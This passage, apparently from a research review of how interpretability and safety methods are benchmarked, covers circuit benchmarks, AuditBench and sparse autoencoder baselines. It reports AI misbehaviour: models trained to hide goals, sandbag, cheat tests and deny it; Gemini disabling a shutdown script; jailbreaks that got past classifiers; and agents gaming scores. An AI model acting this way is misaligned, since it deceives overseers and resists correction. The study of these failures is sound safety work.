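Here $C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the connections. A good method has a high CPR, the performance ratio, and a CMD, the distance from the full model, close to zero. A method whose circuits had $f = 1.5$ at every size would get an excellent CPR of 1.5 but a mediocre CMD of 0.5. Because both scores cover many sizes, researchers cannot report only the size at which their method looks best.

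The best method overall was a form of attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing each connection. On the sentences about Mary and John, the distance between its circuits and GPT-2 small was 0.03, compared with 0.75 for randomly chosen circuits.

These scores measure how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. As Méloux and colleagues showed with their tiny networks, many different circuits can do that. Mueller and colleagues therefore also trained a network with a known circuit, and measured how well each method separated the true connections from the false ones. A perfect ranking scores 1 on this measure, and an uninformative one about 0.5:

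| Method | Distance from GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Score on the known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching with average activations | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Attribution patching with altered prompts | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Best overall method | 0.03 | 0.71 |

The two columns disagree sharply. Exact patching, which replaces each connection in turn and measures the effect, matched GPT-2 small most closely but did worse than random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run this slow method on too few examples, and that the effects of replacing single connections may not predict the effect of replacing many together. There was only one known circuit, so chance may also have contributed. Still, the first column alone would not have revealed the method's poor result on the known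 circuit.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports newer scores from a competition on the same benchmark. One team averaged the rankings from four methods and reached a CPR of 2.43 on the sentences about Mary and John in GPT-2 small. The best overall method from the original study had scored 1.85 there, and exact patching 2.30. Another team discarded connections that helped in some samples of the data and hurt in others. Its circuits matched or slightly beat the earlier distances on several tasks but did worse on multiple-choice questions in Llama, with a distance of 0.45 against 0.09 for the best earlier method. The teams left many combinations of task and model untested, and Arad and colleagues found no clear winner.

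### Looking for a variable

In MIB's other track, researchers propose an algorithm that the model might use and try to find one of the algorithm's variables in the model's activations. For example, adding 17 and 25 by hand involves carrying a 1. Suppose researchers use a method to locate where a model stores the carry. The evaluators run the model on 30 + 47, which has no carry, copy the activation from that location, and insert it in the same place while the model adds 17 and 25. If the location is right, the answer should change from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of such swaps that have the predicted effect.

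These are some of the results for Gemma-2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, averaged over its layers:

| Variable | Supervised search | Selected neurons | Selected SAE features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right option in a colour question | 77 | 63 | 51 | 44 |
| Continent of a city | 75 | 66 | 64 | 48 |
| Carry in addition | 31 | 33 | 32 | 29 |

Distributed alignment search, the supervised method, usually ranked first, but it had an advantage because it used the proposed algorithm to learn which directions to look for. The comparison between neurons and sparse autoencoder features is fairer because researchers selected both with the same procedure. The features did no better than the neurons. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly compared with simple methods on AxBench, a benchmark for steering.

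The questions about cities come from RAVEL, an earlier benchmark that tests whether a method can isolate one attribute of an entity. For example, changing the continent that a model associates with Paris should not change the language it associates with the city. SAEBench, another benchmark, is narrower than MIB because it compares sparse autoencoders only with one another.

The results for the carry are hard to interpret. Mueller and colleagues accept that Gemma-2 may store a carry that none of the methods could find, or may add in some other way. Claude, for example, describes the schoolbook method but adds along parallel paths. Since the right answer for the carry is a hypothesis about the model and not a known fact, a low score on this track may mean that the hypothesis is wrong.

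A high score can also mislead. In the later competition, one team beat the supervised search on Llama by allowing non-linear transformations of the activations, which raised the score for a city's continent from 75 to 84 and for its country from 58 to 70. Arad and colleagues warn that very flexible methods can find almost any feature, including ones the model does not have. A simpler version of the team's method did about as well as the flexible one, which is somewhat reassuring, but running both on randomised networks would be a more direct check.

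### Auditing games with human teams

Circuit benchmarks use short tasks with known answers, whereas investigators in an auditing game do not know what kind of behaviour to look for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. Marks's group had trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of the four teams that investigated the model discovered its objective.

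That is an impressive result for a hidden goal, even though Nanda and colleagues criticised this game for letting investigators search incriminating training documents. But four teams are too few to estimate how often investigators would succeed, and teams that have heard the answer can't play again to try another tool.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game with the same difficulties, in which a single team looked for models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. The researchers used several promising techniques, including sparse autoencoders and probes, only after the game, when they already knew which models were underperforming. The paper rightly treats the results as weak evidence that the techniques would have worked during the game.

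### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can be restarted from scratch any number of times. They trained versions of Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version quietly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treats everyone else normally.

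They planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of the models then confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. They used two methods for this as well, one that showed the model discreet answers to imitate and another that also penalised confessions. That makes

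$$14 \times 2 \times 2 = 56$$

models. The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most trials it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. Each tool had 16 trials on every model.

| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat and varied text-completion prompts | 58.0% |
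| Chat and varied prompts to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat and varied openings for the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not use interpretability. A helper model writes many different prompts, and the agent reads the responses. When the agent had to write such prompts itself, it did no better than with chat alone. The agent never used the plain text-completion tool in two-thirds of the trials where it was available.

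Tools that read or alter the model's activations sometimes helped. One model expressed scepticism towards AI regulation, but only when a specific law came up. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 trials with chat alone, 8 with sparse autoencoder features about regulation and criticism of governments, and 15 with varied text-completion prompts. The features therefore helped but were not necessary.

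In other cases, a tool found the right evidence but the agent didn't use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the known tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering towards honesty made investigations worse, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues call this difference between a tool's output and an investigator's success the "tool-to-agent gap". The gap may narrow as agents improve, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is already well behind the best models of late 2026.

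The scoring leaves out two difficulties of a real audit. All 56 models have a hidden behaviour, but a real auditor may be examining a model that has none and must avoid reporting one. A real auditor also has to work out which theory is right, so giving a company ten theories, nine of them wrong, would not be enough.

### Whether planted mechanisms resemble natural ones

Greenblatt's worry that a scheming model built for testing might be easier to catch than a natural one applies to all these benchmarks. Casper and colleagues note that planting a trojan tends to create an especially strong link between the trigger and the output. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training like theirs changes a small, readable part of a model's representations. Other planted mechanisms are strange in ways that have little to do with difficulty, such as the tiny gradients in Gupta and colleagues'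 networks.

If a planted mechanism is easier to find than a natural one, a method that misses it will probably miss natural ones too, and finding it is only a minimum requirement. But if the planted mechanism is strange, a good method may fail for reasons that would never arise in an ordinary model. Casper and colleagues were therefore unsure how much failure on their trojans should count against a tool.

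In a 2025 online discussion of this problem, one researcher argued that people who build more capable models can use loose methods because public benchmarks soon expose bad ideas, while interpretability researchers lack such benchmarks and must design their own checks. One of InterpBench's creators answered that models with known mechanisms could serve as those benchmarks. The first researcher agreed that such models were very valuable, but said that if researchers train a model in a realistic way, they can't be sure it learned the algorithm they expected. If they force it to learn a particular algorithm, the training or the algorithm may be unrealistic. Either way, a rising score on InterpBench deserves less trust than a rising score on a test of general knowledge.

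Researchers can find out how much this dilemma matters by planting the same thing in several ways. AuditBench shows that it matters a lot. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of trials on models that had learned from documents and then imitated discreet answers, but in only 22.2% on models that had learned from conversations and received penalties for confessing. With varied text-completion prompts, it succeeded in 86.6% of trials on the easier group. On the harder group, no tool, including these prompts, beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points, so a team that had tested only the easier group would have been far too confident in the tools.

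Nobody knows which group of models in AuditBench is more like a model that developed a hidden goal by itself. A tool that worked on all the kinds of model would deserve more trust than one that worked on a single kind, although every model in the benchmark acquired its behaviour through deliberate, narrow training.

More realistic models alone would not give the field a shared test, because researchers want different things from their methods. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues describe the field's standards as still evolving and sort mechanistic research into six orientations with different goals and assumptions. Two are the pragmatic and ambitious programmes. The other four are studying how models learn, tracing the causes of behaviour over time, training models to interpret themselves, and automating the discovery of mechanisms.

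Barez and colleagues propose a common framework with five dimensions for evaluating claims, but each existing benchmark suits only some of the aims of interpretability research. MIB scores circuits in finished models, so it cannot test an explanation of how a circuit formed during training. An agent can get full marks on AuditBench by naming a hidden behaviour without learning anything about the mechanism behind it. That would satisfy many safety teams, but not researchers who want to reverse-engineer the model.

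## Whether interpretability methods beat simpler ones

A safety team looking for a model's hidden behaviour will usually choose whichever tool finds it with the least effort. In AuditBench, the best tools were collections of varied prompts, not methods that read activations. Researchers have compared interpretability methods with simpler ones most thoroughly for sparse autoencoders, which received much of the field's effort after 2023. Sparse autoencoders have mostly done worse than simpler methods when researchers knew in advance which concept they were looking for.

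### What the internal scores leave out

At first, researchers mostly judged sparse autoencoders by sparsity and reconstruction error, which can be measured without an outside task. Sparsity, or $L_0$, is the average number of features active on each token. Reconstruction error is the squared difference between an activation and the autoencoder's copy of it, usually divided by the error from always guessing the average activation. More active features make the copy more accurate but harder to interpret, so researchers tried to reduce the error at a given level of sparsity.

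A third score, "loss recovered", is meant to show whether the copy keeps what the model needs. Researchers run the model with the copy in place of the real activation and measure how well it predicts text:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{full}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{full}}$ is the loss of the intact model, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is the loss with the copy, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss with the activation set to zero. Zeroing a whole layer's activations degrades the model's performance so severely that almost any copy looks good by comparison.

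Take an invented example in which the three losses are 2.0, 2.6 and 12.0. The score is

$$\frac{12.0 - 2.6}{12.0 - 2.0} = 0.94$$

A loss of $L$ means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of $e^{-L}$. This probability is about 13.5% for the intact model, 7.4% with the autoencoder's copy and 1 in 160,000 with zeros. The copy scores 94% even though it nearly halves the probability. If a smaller model trained with 1% of the computing power also had a loss of 2.6, inserting the autoencoder would raise the loss as much as cutting the computing power used for training by 99%.

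In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. It recovered 98.2% of the loss, but when its reconstruction replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power. Gao and colleagues consider this comparison more natural than loss recovered, and *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) cites the 10% figure as a drawback of the method. That figure is for a reconstruction at one layer, and tracing a circuit through several layers would require several reconstructions.

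An autoencoder can reproduce a model's activations perfectly and still be useless for explaining the model. Gao and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with unlimited features could give every possible activation its own feature. Only one feature would be active at a time and the error would be zero, but the result would be a lookup table that doesn't show how the model organises information. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested a less extreme case, using artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading designs found only 7–9% of the true features while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), autoencoders recovered 94–98% of the loss but scored only 0.08–0.10 on removing a misleading cue from a classifier, where 1 would be complete success.

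Scores for how well people or language models can describe features can also be misleadingly high. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier study by Steven Bills and others, who found a feature that responds to "stop" in "don't stop" and "can't stop". The study's automatic scoring method gave the description "stop" a high score, although the feature does not respond to most uses of that word. In *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind imagine an autoencoder in which most features each respond to one rare pair of words, while a few uninterpretable features account for everything useful it does. Its average score would be high because most of its features are easy to describe, so they recommend weighting each feature's score by how often it is active.

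### Steering towards a chosen concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making a model bring a chosen concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers. Its co-authors include Potts, who has defended interpretability against its sceptics. The study used two Gemma-2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and tested 500 concepts at each of two layers. The concepts came from published labels of sparse autoencoder features, so each had a feature that supposedly represented it.

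For each concept, the steered model answered ten ordinary instructions. The researchers used five of them to choose the best of 14 steering strengths and the other five to score the method. A language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and being fluent ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

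An answer with two 2s and a 1 scores 1.5, and an answer with any 0 scores 0. This scoring penalises steering so strong that the model talks about the bridge and ignores the question.

A separate detection test measured how well each method distinguished texts that contained the concept from texts that did not, including some that used a related word in another sense. The metric, AUROC, is the chance that a method rates a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

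| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
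| Counting words | not tested | 0.914 |

Difference in means, one of the simplest methods of its kind, subtracts the average activation for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it, and uses the result as a direction. It beat the sparse autoencoders on both tests. Prompting was much better still at steering, averaging about 0.71 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger one.

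Counting words, which does not use the model's activations, detected concepts nearly as well as the best methods, so much of the detection test must depend on words that give the concept away. Good detection also did not guarantee good steering. Using labelled examples to choose autoencoder features raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse.

Wu and colleagues attribute the autoencoders' results partly to poor labels, which tend to describe single words and miss abstract ideas. They do not conclude that steering has failed, since their own method, ReFT-r1, also works by changing activations and performed fairly close to fine-tuning. That result is less convincing because they also designed the benchmark.

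### Better features for steering

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) tested the explanation about labels. Jørgensen and Hansen kept the autoencoders for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 but replaced the automatic labels with tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For example, they labelled a feature "baseball" if it was active mostly in posts with that tag. They also required each tag to appear at least 50 times, discarded features that seemed unlikely to affect the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches. Features for several of the sites steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Randomly chosen features with their original labels did about as badly as before, so the improvement probably did not come from an easier set-up alone.

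Prompting still scored higher than steering with autoencoders. Its score also rose, perhaps because "baseball" is a simpler concept than many in AxBench, which may also explain part of the autoencoders' gain. Jørgensen and Hansen respond that steering almost matched prompting on the part of the score that measures the concept. But keeping the 50 best matches only shows that some features steer well. A developer usually starts with a concept, and may find that none of those features represents it.

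Experiments in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) suggest why labels are a poor guide to what features do. Researchers asked a model for the colour of grass and found two active features that both seemed to mean "green". Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect on it. The second feature fed into others concerned with programmers' colour codes. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

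They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which steered the model on a given prompt, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick it out. A perfect score is 0, and random ranking averages 0.5. Opus scored 0.457, barely better than chance, when it saw the texts that activated each feature most, which are the usual evidence for a feature's meaning. Adding the words each feature promotes and the later features it connects to improved the score to 0.355. Ten groups make a small test, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

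### Recognising harmful requests

Smith and colleagues chose a task on which they expected sparse autoencoders to have an advantage. The task was to detect harmful requests, including ones in a form that the detector had not seen in training. An ordinary linear probe uses every number in an activation, so it may learn accidental patterns in its training data. The researchers reasoned that a probe limited to a few meaningful features would have less opportunity to do so.

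The training data contained 4,046 examples of harmful and harmless requests to the larger Gemma-2 model. The researchers disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, for instance by asking the model to play a character. They also made some harmless requests look dangerous, for instance by asking only how many words a harmful text contained. The final test had 3,850 examples from different collections of requests. It used two new jailbreaks and two new ways of making harmless requests look dangerous, such as asking the model to repeat a text in capitals.

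The linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 0.999 on unfamiliar requests. Probes that used a single autoencoder feature did much worse. Probes that used about 20 features matched the linear probe on familiar kinds of request but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

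The autoencoders had evidently lost some of the relevant information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the autoencoders' copies of the activations instead of the real ones, its AUROC fell by only 0.002 on familiar requests but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Other possible explanations are that "harmful intent" is not a simple combination of a few concepts, or that the features represent misleading patterns just as clearly as useful ones.

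Marks, who ran the auditing game with a hidden objective, objected that even a perfect sparse autoencoder might have done worse than probes in this comparison. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, and that there had never been a strong reason to expect this. Another reader suggested that a feature might capture the model's own concept of harm, which could differ slightly from the one in the test data, in which case predicting whether the model will refuse a request would be a better test. The DeepMind researchers replied that people need to detect harmful intent, so if probes find it and autoencoders don't, that counts against autoencoders whatever the reason.

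This reply is right about the value of a practical tool, but the suggested test would be fairer for someone who wants to know what the model represents. The winning method also uses activations, so the result doesn't justify ignoring a model's internals. Marks, however, would count a probe used only as a classifier as an ordinary baseline.

### More than a hundred probing tasks

A single task might have suited the autoencoders badly, so Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 data sets, each with a yes-or-no question such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. They imagined a practitioner who already has five standard methods and asked whether adding autoencoder probes would help. For each data set, the practitioner picks the method that does best on validation data, then measures it on separate test data. If the autoencoders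 are useful, the test score should rise when their probes are added to the options.

With plenty of clean data, the practitioner chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 data sets, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers then made the tasks harder in four ways:

- **Little data.** They used as few as two training examples.
- **Imbalance.** As few as 5% of the examples had one of the two answers.
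- **Wrong labels.** They flipped up to half of the training labels.
- **Changed inputs.** They tested eight of the probes on altered text, such as translations.

The autoencoders gave no consistent advantage in any of these conditions, and one failure shows why. A feature for the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French ones, because it did not respond to the French phrase. Although its description was clear, the feature represented an English expression rather than the idea of a living room.

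Anthropic had earlier found a slight advantage for autoencoder probes that used each feature's strongest response anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues had been reading only the last token. When they copied Anthropic's approach on 60 of the data sets, the share on which autoencoders won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then gave the ordinary probes a good way to use the whole text too, and the share fell to 8.7%. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni and Engels say they kept getting promising results that "would disappear" once they had worked hard on a baseline.

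Tests of unlearning, which means removing dangerous knowledge from a model, went no better. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Eoin Farrell and others tried to suppress a model's knowledge of bioweapons by fixing the values of related autoencoder features, but this worked less well than existing methods. A few tests elsewhere succeeded, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for searching text) when little labelled data was available, but Smith and colleagues thought most of these successes were niche or contrived.

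Together, these results persuaded the DeepMind team to give sparse autoencoders lower priority. In late 2025, the team said that in the six months after Anthropic's 2023 paper on the method, it had learned little about whether autoencoders would make activations readable. Practical tasks would have shown sooner that its prediction about more robust classifiers was mostly false, and the team doubted that it could have confidently decided to cut back without such tasks. It also noted that autoencoders had not beaten ordinary steering vectors in the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

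Outside tasks can also miss problems. The 113 data sets have become a standard test, and Goodfire used them in 2026 to check some ways of training autoencoders with fewer resources. The probing tasks showed almost no loss in quality, but reconstruction error revealed damage on rare tokens with unusually large activations.

### Finding concepts nobody had named

All these comparisons started with a known concept, which Peng and colleagues argue is the wrong use for sparse autoencoders. In steering and probing, a researcher supplies the concept, whereas in discovery the concept is the result, so nobody can build a labelled data set for it beforehand. For example, an auditor may want to know what biases a model's decisions, or a medical researcher may want to know what in patient notes predicts an illness.

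Some of the evidence for this view comes from the studies with the worst results for autoencoders. Smith and colleagues found that one of the autoencoder features that best separated their harmful and harmless examples responded to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The researchers corrected this before running their comparison, so the autoencoders contributed to the linear probes' better results.

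Kantamneni and colleagues made similar discoveries. In a data set of human and AI writing, a punctuation feature led them to notice that the AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. In a well-known collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a feature for bad grammar repeatedly conflicted with the labels. Three language models then judged 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority answer differed from the official label for 25% of them. On these disputed sentences, the single feature was considerably more accurate than an ordinary probe.

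But the ordinary probe could have led to both discoveries. When the researchers ran it over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it also responded most to punctuation. It flagged many of the wrongly labelled sentences too. They still found autoencoders easier to use, because public tools already describe the features. They also expect a probe to reveal only the most important pattern, whereas an autoencoder can reveal several.

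Anthropic continues to use sparse autoencoders for discovery. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026), researchers look for transcripts in which a model behaves worryingly and examine which features were active. Even a short transcript can yield thousands of feature activations, many of which concern only syntax or word choice. Kevin Der and colleagues therefore averaged the model's activations over a whole conversation turn before training the autoencoder. In one example, a model wrongly said that 95 was the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary autoencoder's strongest features were about arithmetic and digits, while the new one's top feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

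Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the two sets of features and preferred the new ones as a full description of a turn 77% of the time. But it picked the right turn out of ten less often with the new features (74%) than with the other set (95%). Both sets came from autoencoders, so the comparison does not show whether a language model that only read the transcript would have noticed the same things.

The best remaining argument for sparse autoencoders is therefore that they help with discovery, but the evidence for this is mostly examples. Kantamneni and Engels suggest testing it by giving people a short time to do a lot of interpretability work, with and without autoencoders. AuditBench is close to such a test. In its case about AI regulation, autoencoder features helped the agent find the hidden behaviour, but varied prompts helped more.

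### What makes a baseline fair

These disputes often come down to whether both sides had the same resources, starting with data. AxBench gave its supervised methods 144 examples per concept, which a language model wrote for less than \$0.00006 each, or under one cent in total. Gao and colleagues trained their GPT-4 autoencoder on 40 billion tokens. That text needed no labels, though, and one autoencoder serves for every concept it has learned. If training costs $F$ and a labelled data set costs $c$ per concept, the autoencoder becomes cheaper only after

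$$N > \frac{F}{c}$$

concepts, assuming that using it is free. With an invented training cost of \$10,000 and AxBench's price for data, $N$ is more than a million. The calculation changes completely when someone else has already paid for the training, as Google DeepMind did for Gemma-2, or when suitable examples are hard to get.

Marks thinks most of the value of interpretability lies in cases of the latter kind. In one of his experiments, a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies had learned to use gender as a cue. His team removed the cue with sparse autoencoder features, without any labelled examples that separated gender from profession. Someone later showed that deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than he thought, but not that a word filter would be enough in general. Another participant doubted that the problem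 would arise often, because a team willing to put so much effort into interpretability could collect better examples instead.

Tuning matters as much as data. If someone trains probes on dozens of autoencoders and reports the one with the best test score, that score is partly due to luck, so Kantamneni and colleagues chose using validation data instead. Their comparison was not perfectly even, because they ran every task at the layer where the ordinary probes did best. A critic pointed out that a concept might have a clean feature at another layer. One of the researchers agreed that the choice of layer could somewhat favour the ordinary probes, but expected the effect to be small.

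Steering also requires access to a model's activations, while anyone who can chat with a model can prompt it. Prompting has a further advantage in AxBench because developers train chatbots to follow instructions. The comparison is still fair for a developer who only wants the model to mention baseball. It would be a poor one if users were trying to talk the model out of its instructions, since AxBench's main scores do not measure how well a method resists that.

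### Why Gemini resisted being shut down

The easiest baseline is often to read what the model wrote. The Google DeepMind team used it to investigate a case that looked like a serious safety problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of mathematics problems in a computer terminal, where it had to run a command to get each new problem. A message warned that if the model asked for the next problem, the computer would shut it down before it could finish. The model could see the shutdown script and sometimes disabled it and carried on, occasionally even after being explicitly asked to allow the shutdown.

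Gemini's failure to allow a shutdown could have been a sign that it wanted to preserve itself. Examining the activations of such a large model would have taken substantial resources, so the researchers first read its written reasoning. Gemini seemed confused about its priorities, because it could not both finish the problems and accept the shutdown. To test this explanation, the researchers stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took precedence over everything else, and Gemini then complied every time.

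The experiment is good but not conclusive evidence that the model was confused. A model acting to keep itself running would have had little reason to obey the clearer instruction, though it might have complied if it identified the situation as a likely test. The method works only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing, and the newest models' reasoning is becoming harder to monitor. Nobody has shown that sparse autoencoders would do better when the reasoning is missing or misleading, but reading it would then no longer be an adequate baseline.

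## How the results compare with robustness and alignment work

Hendrycks and Segerie believe interpretability deserves less of a safety team's time than other fields do. This could be true even if an interpretability method beats its baseline on one task, so judging it requires comparing results across fields. Robustness research and parts of alignment research make their side of this comparison easier because they produce scores that other people can try to beat.

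### How robustness researchers keep score

In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda. People could not see any difference, but an image classifier was now confident that the animal was a gibbon. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example, and they score a model by how often an attacker can produce one. For a classifier $f$ and $n$ test images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, the attack success rate is

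$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{some } \delta \in \Delta \text{ gives } f(x_i+\delta) \ne y_i\big]$$

The set $\Delta$ contains the changes an attacker may make to an input, such as changing each pixel by at most a certain amount. Once researchers agree on $\Delta$, anyone with access to the model can attack it, and a successful attack needs no interpretation. Two teams can therefore agree on whether someone has broken a defence even if they disagree about why it works. Interpretability has no equivalent, since people who disagree about an explanation often disagree about what would refute it.

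The version for chatbots has to be more elaborate, because someone must decide which answers count as harmful. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) paid people to attack Anthropic's safeguards against questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Each attack targeted eight questions. A language model graded the answers and counted one as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as an answer from an unprotected model. An attack that succeeded on more than five questions was a "high-risk vulnerability", and the score was the number of these per thousand attempts.

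### Defences that passed and then fell

Nobody can try every change in $\Delta$, so a published attack success rate covers only the attacks researchers tried, and the true rate may be much higher. A defence can do very well against a fixed set of attacks and then fail against an attacker who studies the defence and looks for a way around it.

This happened with Anthropic's own safeguards. An earlier version had done well in testing, but further work found two new families of attack, which disguised the request or the answer so that neither looked harmful by itself. Cunningham's team built a replacement. The paid attackers found no way to get detailed answers to all eight questions, but experts outside the payment programme found one using automated tools and a lot of effort.

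Some recent defences have not yet faced this kind of test. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, replayed recorded attacks on a model from the company Reflection AI, and their monitor cut the share that succeeded unnoticed from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attacker had never received any feedback from the monitor, so it had no chance to adapt. Even without adapting, it still had at least one unnoticed success on 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested, down from 77. A low rate per attempt is less reassuring when attempts are cheap. If each had an independent 0.56% chance, someone who made 100 would succeed at least once with probability

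$$1 - (1 - 0.0056)^{100} \approx 0.43$$

The stated class of attack can also leave out attacks that matter. Much of the research on images concerns tiny changes to pixels, and Bereska (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness*, points out that even this restricted problem remains unsolved. A common measure has therefore not made models robust, but it has let researchers find out fairly quickly when a defence doesn't work. In interpretability, researchers claimed for years that saliency maps such as guided backpropagation explained a network before anyone tested them on one with random weights.

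### Alignment failures with a score

Alignment researchers have begun to measure some of their targets in a similar way. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy, compliance with jailbreaks and the invention of facts. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, received a score and tried again. On each benchmark the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

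$$c = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of $c$ over three to five benchmarks. A method that scored 0.8, 0.8 and 0 would have an ordinary average of 0.53 but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent gained nothing by neglecting one benchmark. An evaluator also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

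For all ten failures, the leading method improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Optimising a single benchmark did not produce a method that generalised, so an interpretability method that does well on one test may not generalise either.

The team also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favours the agents because only they could revise their methods, and because their result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples raised the model's score on a behavioural audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the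 version Anthropic released.

These results are clearer than most interpretability projects can offer, partly because Chen and colleagues picked failures that already had benchmarks. They acknowledge that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is new or rare. Many people who want to look inside models worry about those failures in particular. Agents can also game the scores. The researchers caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance.

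The work also drew on interpretability. To stop jailbreaks, the agents combined safety training with edits to the direction in a model's activations that controls whether it refuses a request. Andy Arditi and colleagues, including Nanda, had identified that direction in 2024. Alignment research therefore doesn't deserve all the credit for the jailbreak fixes, though it is hard to say how much the edits contributed.

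### Readable networks and robust networks

Casper argued in the *Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* that the study of interpretability is inseparable from the study of adversarial examples. One reason is that making an image classifier more interpretable often makes it more robust, and vice versa. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that an attacker has altered, tends to produce clearer saliency maps. In 2019 Logan Engstrom and colleagues found that adversarial training also made it much easier to describe pictures of what a network's internal parts respond to. Conversely, researchers have made networks harder to fool by penalising messy saliency maps during training.

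Some arithmetic suggests why. Let $g_j$ be the gradient for pixel value $j$, meaning how fast the output changes as that value changes. An attacker who may change every value by up to $\varepsilon$ can shift the output by about

$$\varepsilon \sum_j \lvert g_j \rvert$$

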